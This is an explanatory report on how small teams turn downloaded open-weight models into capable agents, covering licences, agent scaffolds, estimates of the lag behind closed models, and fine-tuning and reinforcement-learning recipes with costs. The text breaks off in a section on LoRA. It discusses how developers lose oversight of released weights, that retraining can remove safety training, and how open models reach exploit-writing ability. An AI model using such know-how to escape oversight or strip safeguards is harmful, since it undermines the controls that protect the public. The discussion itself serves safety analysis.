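# How small teams turn open-weight models into frontier-level agents, and why weaker oversight raises the risk

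## What is an open-weight model, and what makes it an agent?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or most of OpenAI's GPT models, only through its developer's service. Either kind becomes an agent when it pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and small teams around the world build agents on them. In this report, a small team is anything from a lone developer to a few dozen people who did not carry out the first, expensive stage of the model's training. How much these teams can add to a downloaded model's abilities matters for safety because its developer cannot watch, limit or withdraw the copies that other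 people run.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by adjusting them whenever the model makes a mistake. The trained model's abilities are stored in its weights.

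*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts worked on, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but someone who downloads the finished weights pays none of this.

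Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score the attempts, for instance by running the code against a set of tests, so people don't have to grade each one.

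*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a recent family of open models, describes post-training as "eliciting, refining and adding model capabilities". Eliciting an ability already in the weights from pre-training presumably takes fewer resources than adding a new one, and much of the argument about small teams depends on how much they can achieve through elicitation. The K2-Horizon team also trained a separate expert model for each domain and then merged the weights, partly because a single expert needs less computing power and separate teams can train their experts on separate machines.

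Running the finished model is called inference. Text goes in, text comes out, and the weights stay as they were.

### What a download contains, and what the licence allows

Few downloadable models are "open source", though people often use the label for all of them. Most releases leave out the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. A fully open model comes with its data and code as well. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as examples. He treats openness as a spectrum and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, because the company releases much of their data but not all. A team with only the weights can run and retrain a model, but it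 can't repeat the pre-training or check what went into it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that downstream users can use and modify "in unrestricted ways". This is technically true, since nothing in the model file prevents it, though licences can impose legal limits. Many developers use standard permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, modify, sell and pass on the model provided they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models use MIT, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, found that the leading Chinese developers' licensing became more restrictive during 2026.

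Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of their cases. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page lets anyone run, fine-tune, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two conditions:

- A business that gives third parties access to the model, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.
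- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The first also exempts end-user products that only embed the model in particular features or in an agent's software, which covers much of what a start-up might want to do. A company could sell a coding agent built on Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, and would have to display a label only if sales grew very large.

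Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has a similar clause for hosting businesses, but the threshold is $10 billion a year and the condition is a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. According to *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the release by the technology firm noze, the rest of the text follows the MIT licence almost exactly. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash carries the plain MIT licence. Some other developers, including the Chinese company MiniMax, prohibit particular uses. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. In practice they bind large companies with something to lose, and a small team can mostly ignore them. A company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, which Tse and colleagues call "one-directional".

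### How the loop works

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. A scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around the model that lets it act by giving it tools, memory and a loop to act in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the design of one scaffold, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, in enough detail to follow a task through it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug in the part of a program that handles logins. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to do something, such as display the contents of a file. If it is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result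 to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The new information shapes the model's next output, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a plausible run for a bug of this sort. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a fault flagged by an automatic style checker and runs the tests a final time. The model chooses each step, and the scaffold executes the commands, collects the output and manages permissions. The full record of a run is called a trajectory, and trajectories are also used to train later models.

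The weights do not change while the agent works. Whatever it has learned about the login code is stored as text in the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls and fill that window. Once the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version, which lets the agent continue but may lose a detail it will need. Such choices are part of the scaffold's design, and they are one reason the same weights can perform well in one scaffold and badly in another.

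Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference between a chatbot and an agent in mathematical form. When developers train a model to give single answers, they maximise the expected score of one response, E[r(a)], where a is the response and r its score. The episode is over as soon as the model has replied. For an agent they maximise

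E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with 0 < γ < 1,

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes there, R is the reward for that action, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Two difficulties come with the longer formula. The agent never sees the full state s, only an observation of it, such as the one file it has just opened. And the reward may arrive only at the end, when the tests pass or fail, so the training algorithm has to work out which of perhaps a hundred earlier actions deserved the credit. A model can therefore be very good at answering questions about code and still be poor at repairing a program.

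A scaffold built for one model can easily work with another. Codex's code is public, and Bolin writes that it will work with any service that follows the same published interface. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that it ran many of its own tests in Claude Code, the scaffold of its American competitor Anthropic. So a small team that downloads a model does not have to write the software that turns it into an agent, though writing its own may give better results.

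### Who counts as small, and what they can change

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so no ordinary computer can run it. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This is a fair point about fine-tuning but a weaker one about simply using the model, because the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven companies hosting it on the day Willison wrote. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $15 per million output tokens.

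A small team can be anything from a lone developer to a funded start-up. A lone developer can rent access to a large model by the token and write a scaffold for it, or retrain a much smaller model at home. Volunteers also shrink large models by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation. About a week after the release of GLM-5.3, noze counted 74,544 downloads of one set of shrunken copies, and judged that such versions bring the model within reach of a laboratory's hardware. An academic group has more expertise than money. It can run training experiments on models of moderate size, and it usually publishes the method for others to use. A funded start-up can buy a lot of computing power. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 with continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to a Moonshot statement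 recorded by Willison (2026). Cursor is near the upper limit of what counts as small, so its results don't show what a hobbyist can achieve.

Small teams can make a downloaded model more capable in three ways. They can train it further, build a better scaffold without changing the weights, or apply methods developed after the model's release, such as a more efficient training algorithm or a better way of using computing power at inference. These newer methods can give an old model abilities that nobody measured at release.

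There is good evidence that later training can matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power while the model is in use. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pre-trained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and credits every gain to post-training. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. The jump shows how much the base could still improve, but Z.ai is a large developer working on its own model, so the result doesn't show what an outside team could have done with the same base.

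### The dispute about improvement

Before today's agents existed, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that downloadable models become more hazardous as fine-tuning gets cheaper. They treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and examine only hazard, meaning how severe and how common the sources of harm are.

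Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lowers the cost of fine-tuning by training a small set of added numbers instead of the full weights. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of parameters to train by a factor of about 10,000 and appeared to perform about as well as full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with quantisation reduced the memory needed 15-fold. Volunteers can also share the cost by pooling distant computers for one training run, or by fine-tuning separate models and merging them.

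The argument then has two branches, misuse and oversight. Cheaper fine-tuning does not change a would-be attacker's motives, but it lowers the cost of an attack by making it easier to retrain a model to coach the attacker. It also helps defenders, which raises the cost again. Chan and colleagues judge that the net effect favours attackers, so that more of them find an attack worthwhile. Oversight becomes harder because, if many groups can build capable models, many more models need testing for dangerous abilities. Such testing is slow and expensive, and the people responsible for the models may be anonymous.

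This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Its least certain part is the judgement about the net effect, since Chan and colleagues themselves call the balance between attack and defence uncertain. They also list real benefits, including safety research by academic laboratories and models adapted to minority languages. They leave open the important question of how much a small model improves when it is trained on a stronger model's outputs. Some researchers they cite found that it improves drastically, while others found that only the look of its answers improves.

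Scott Alexander took a more relaxed view of capability in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a footnote, he recalls the objections that he and others raised in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory (the frontier is the highest capability among publicly available models). Progress turned out to depend on computing power and training at scale. Alexander concludes that people with open weights "can use it but not improve upon it".

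Alexander's remark is wrong if taken literally, because the same essay warns that anybody can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. The more charitable reading is that outsiders can redirect a model's abilities but cannot push them up to or past the frontier, which Alexander puts about six months ahead of the best open-weight models. On that reading, Alexander and Chan and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. The 2023 paper's argument requires only that retraining makes a downloaded model more capable of something dangerous, not that small groups overtake the leading laboratories. The next sections test Alexander's remark against the evidence on whether a small team can also close some of the gap to the best closed agents.

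## How far behind the frontier are the best open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones on widely used tests, and often further behind on unfamiliar or long tasks. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten, with Alexander's six months near the middle. Much of the spread comes from which tests people run and which dates they count as the start and end of the gap.

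### How to compute a lag

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated it for major open-weight releases since May 2024. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. He used scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, because the index keeps one scale over time.

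Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

In symbols, let T(s) be the first date on which a closed model scored s or higher. Then

lag at release = d − T(s), for an open-weight model with score s released on date d

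lag today = t − T(s*), where t is today and s* is the best open-weight score so far.

The current lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. If a new best open-weight model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind the frontier on release, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each drop and average 109. Release-day figures alone therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on a typical day.

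The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 24 and offered it through its own service, promising the weights by November 4 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from the announcement would cut the lag to 53 days, but outsiders could not yet download or retrain the model then.

All these figures describe the past. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3 with 368 points against K3.1 Pro's 337, and nobody can yet measure how long open-weight models will take to reach 368.

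### The estimates side by side

Several organisations made their own estimates during 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also keeps a cybersecurity version, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open software, gave a figure in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

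| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day from January to May, on many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks, from release date to release date | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
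| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity benchmarks, counted up to October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag depends on a generous rule for what counts as catching up. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of them, they treated it as having plausibly caught up. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's would raise the average lag to six months. The score gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

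CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It estimated the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tasks together, on a scale where a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

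Mozilla's figure is the most direct measure of agents. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also finds a faster doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months, which would bring them level within a year if both rates continued. That projection is tentative, because Mozilla calls its analysis a simplified reproduction and no other estimate points to such rapid convergence.

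Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is closer to AISI's estimate of four to seven months than it looks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting from March and April to October gives a lag of six to seven months, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when the lag was about four to five months. They also warn that some of the scores come from just a few tests.

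### Why the estimates disagree

Even for a single model, the estimated gap can vary widely with the choice of tests. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on an Artificial Analysis index, shows it 2.2 months behind. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier. In CAISI's own tests, it was eight months behind.

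One reason is that developers can train for public benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that a developer can build practice environments that closely mimic the test tasks and train the model in them with reinforcement learning. The model's score then rises by more than its general ability. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because their tasks are unpublished.

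CAISI's results fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, V4 Pro solved 74% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

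A broader 2026 comparison on eight private and nine public benchmarks found that open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six months behind on the public ones. Training for the public tests probably explains part of this difference, but the way private tests are run may also contribute. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on chips it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

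The gap also depends on what is tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was well behind the leading American models at developing software exploits. CAISI calls its comparison preliminary because K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. Mozilla finds K3 ahead in building web interfaces and almost level with a leading closed model on command-line tasks, at 88.3 against 88.8. In expert-graded professional work, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means losing about 63% of head-to-head comparisons under the standard Elo formula. Most of the results behind Mozilla's comparison come from the companies that sell the models.

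Open-weight models seem to be particularly weak at long tasks. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack it only matched one almost seven months old. AISI regards the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Only the planning problem would affect every kind of agent. Mozilla reports a related weakness with long inputs. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

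The gap may be even larger on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work. Mantell and Stewart write that the best closed models did well on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The sample is too small to estimate the lag in months, but the results suggest that benchmark scores somewhat overstate open-weight models' abilities.

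Finally, all these estimates leave out models that nobody outside a laboratory can use. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. Open-weight models may therefore be several months further behind if the comparison includes models that laboratories have built but not yet released.

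In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits on its own, only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do this too. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 is still less capable at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, scoring five points lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

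### Has the lag shrunk since 2024?

How much the lag appears to have narrowed depends heavily on which model is the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But Raschka's figure for DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, is 130 days, or a little over four months. On the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind, so the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro are barely an improvement.

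Cloutier and colleagues see a clearer trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, they took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

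Three eras are very few data points, and the lag in the last one depends on which model counts as its first. The lag is six months if the era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than keeping up with the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI have together released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era.

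On Epoch AI's general index, by contrast, the gap seems to have widened slightly. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. Its later estimates are four months and 8 points, though the 90% confidence interval for the 8 points runs from 7 to 11. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

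In cybersecurity, the lag did shrink. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months by July 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a closed model from June, even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write exploits.

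Open-weight models' lag in general ability has fluctuated since 2024 without a lasting trend, while their cyber lag narrowed and then levelled off. A steady lag still means rapid progress, because open-weight models have to improve as fast as closed ones to maintain it. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded, and open-weight models reached roughly that level within months.

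### What the lag means for a small team

These estimates are for models as their developers released them. CAISI ran its agent tests in a simple standard scaffold with a cap on how much text the model could process. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A team that retrains a model or builds a better scaffold could therefore end up with an agent closer to the frontier than these estimates suggest.

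Hardware limits widen the gap for anyone who wants to run a model privately. The leading open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fit on one server scored 10 points below. According to an August 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. A lone developer working entirely at home may therefore start up to a year behind, compared with only a few months for one who rents access to the largest open-weight models.

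## How does further training make a downloaded model a better agent?

Further training can double or triple a downloaded model's score on tests of agent work. Small teams usually start by fine-tuning the model on records of agents at work, and some then apply reinforcement learning. The cheapest published recipe cost about $2,000, and the most demanding ran on 128 high-end graphics chips (GPUs). The gain depends heavily on the starting model and the training tasks.

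### Tasks, trajectories and fine-tuning

Software repair is a convenient starting point because public code comes with both problems and tests. When a programmer fixes a bug on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the record often includes a description of the bug, the corrected code and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. A team can restore the broken version in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), give the agent the description and run the tests on its repair.

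*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes the whole process. The team, nearly all at the cloud company Nebius, started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249. They removed tasks with unclear descriptions, faulty tests or very large fixes. They also ran the tests 50 times and removed any task whose results varied, since the agent would be rewarded for luck if a test passed at random.

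The starting model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, mostly because it wrote commands in a form the scaffold could not read. For instance, putting two commands in one turn caused an error.

The team let the model try each training task ten times and recorded the trajectories. Of roughly 72,500 attempts, 6,548 ended in a repair that passed the tests. The team fine-tuned the model on only those successes, without help from a stronger model. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights to make the text of the agent's turns more probable. The team left out turns that had triggered a formatting error, so the model would not learn to repeat those errors. After one pass through the data, or about 50 updates to the weights, the score rose to 20.5%.

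### How reinforcement learning uses the failures

Fine-tuning on successes discards more than 90% of the attempts in this case. Reinforcement learning uses failures too, by comparing several attempts at the same task. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind most of these recipes, each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The algorithm then calculates

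advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the text of the two successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of the six failures. A single success in eight attempts would have a larger advantage, about +2.65.

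Golubev and colleagues used a refinement of GRPO called DAPO, which also limits how far one round of training can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt, and let A be the advantage. For each token, the algorithm maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.3) × A ),

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.3. Once a token from a successful attempt has become 30% more probable, or one from a failed attempt 20% less probable, the algorithm stops pushing it. Every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed attempt counts against the model as much as the mistake that ruined it. The method works only because such errors tend to average out over thousands of attempts.

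If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.99⁸ ≈ 92%, so the starting model must already succeed fairly often for training to make progress. Golubev and colleagues also took points off long attempts. This can give failed attempts different rewards, but it only teaches the model to be brief.

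Reinforcement learning can add little when a model starts out weak. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied it directly to Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, and the model's average over three agent tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. It got worse at software repair. Fine-tuning the same model first on a stronger model's trajectories brought its average to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%.

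Golubev and colleagues had prepared their model in the same way, using its own successes. Each round of reinforcement learning then used 300 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the score reached 35.7%. In a second stage, they doubled the maximum number of turns to 80 and removed tasks that the model usually solved or had never solved. The final score was 39.0%, level with the much larger DeepSeek-V3-0324. On newer tasks not in the training data, the agent solved 35.0% of one month's set and 31.7% of the next month's.

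### Cheaper recipes

Golubev and colleagues had 128 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which few universities have. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. The team began with 32 GPUs and three researchers, so they left out reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the trajectories of a stronger open-weight model, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

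They also managed without tests. They picked a function at random from a working program and told the stronger model, the teacher, that there was a bug connected with it. The teacher explored the code and changed something, perhaps tidying it or handling a case that the programmers had overlooked. It then described the change in the style of a bug report and, in a second run, tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. Shen and colleagues measured the overlap as

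r = (lines of the first edit that reappear in the second) / (lines in the first edit).

Shen and colleagues expected high overlap (a high r) to mark good training data, as passing tests does in other recipes. But in experiments with up to 7,400 trajectories, models trained on trajectories with no overlap did as well as those trained on trajectories with complete overlap. The researchers suggest that a model can learn from even a wrong attempt how to search through code and turn an intention into an edit. If so, a team that only fine-tunes can skip the expensive work of building test environments. Reinforcement learning still needs them because it depends on the test score.

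SERA solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, while the model it was trained from solved 24.4%, both with a context window of about 32,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues estimate that beating earlier fully open projects takes $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, including both data and training. For about $9,000, the method should match Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral. With twice the context, however, Devstral scored higher, at 59.1% compared with 54.2% for SERA.

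Training a model for a narrower goal costs less. For $1,300, the team trained a model on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a widely used web framework. It solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. Training on twice as many trajectories from other programs did not bring it to that level. On another program, Sphinx, the same approach scored 37.1%, below the teacher's 43.5%. Dettmers, a SERA co-author, writes in a blog post that a model of this size "will not give you frontier performance right now".

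Raoof and colleagues wanted an agent that was good at more than code. They compared 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each. The model scored 32.3% on a set of 100 software repairs after training on the best source, and zero after training on the worst. Keeping only trajectories with at least five turns also improved results, even when they held the total amount of training text constant. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories, which raised its average over seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%.

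A data source can work well for fine-tuning but poorly for reinforcement learning, or the reverse. A collection of short programming puzzles ranked 85th of 95 sources in the fine-tuning comparison but first of eight for reinforcement learning, perhaps because the puzzles are easy to check and moderately difficult.

Such searches take a lot of compute. The 95 fine-tuning runs took 160 GPU-hours each, or about 15,000 in total, before the team trained the final model. But the team published its data, code and models, so anyone who follows the recipe can skip the search.

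*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to SERA and used reinforcement learning alone. The team, from Ai2 and the University of Washington, trained models to work at a command line. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 13,565 practice tasks, with the field (one of nine), difficulty and kind of user chosen at random. For each update, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight tasks. The team subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25.

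Training raised the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 9B from 21.0% to 33.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks. This put it slightly above Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small closed model, which scored 29.8%. The model failed every attempt at about 40% of the practice tasks it tried, so it learned nothing from them.

Writing the tasks did not require a strong model. Training Qwen 3.5 9B on 3,100 tasks it had written itself raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the test, from 20.5% to 27.3%, compared with 29.6% for the full set. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku.

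| Recipe | Starting model | Training | Score before and after | Hardware and stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on 6,548 of its own successes, then reinforcement learning on 7,249 tasks | SWE-bench Verified: 11.4% to 39.0% | 128 H200 chips, no price given |
| Shen and colleagues (SERA) | Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning on a teacher's trajectories | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% to 49.5% | $2,000 to beat earlier open projects, $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2 |
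| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning on 100,000 of a teacher's trajectories | SWE-bench Verified: 29.1% to 54.0% | No total given |
| Ivison and colleagues (Tmax) | Qwen 3.5 9B | Reinforcement learning on 13,565 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 21.0% to 33.0% | Eight H100 servers for one to two days, plus about $3,150 for sandboxes |

Qwen3-32B has two different starting scores because the teams tested it under different conditions. Raoof and colleagues reported each model's score from the better of two scaffolds.

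The $3,150 for Tmax covers only the sandboxes, at a commercial provider's prices. If each server held the usual eight chips, the run took 64 to 128 GPU-days. At the $50 per GPU-day implied by SERA's figures, the chips would add $3,200 to $6,400, for a total of very roughly $6,000 to $10,000. A start-up could easily afford that, and so could some individuals, but the total is for a single successful run and excludes the cost of any failed runs.

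### What LoRA saves

Memory is often the first obstacle for a team with few chips. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store each weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, while a single H100 has 80.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

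W′ = W + BA,

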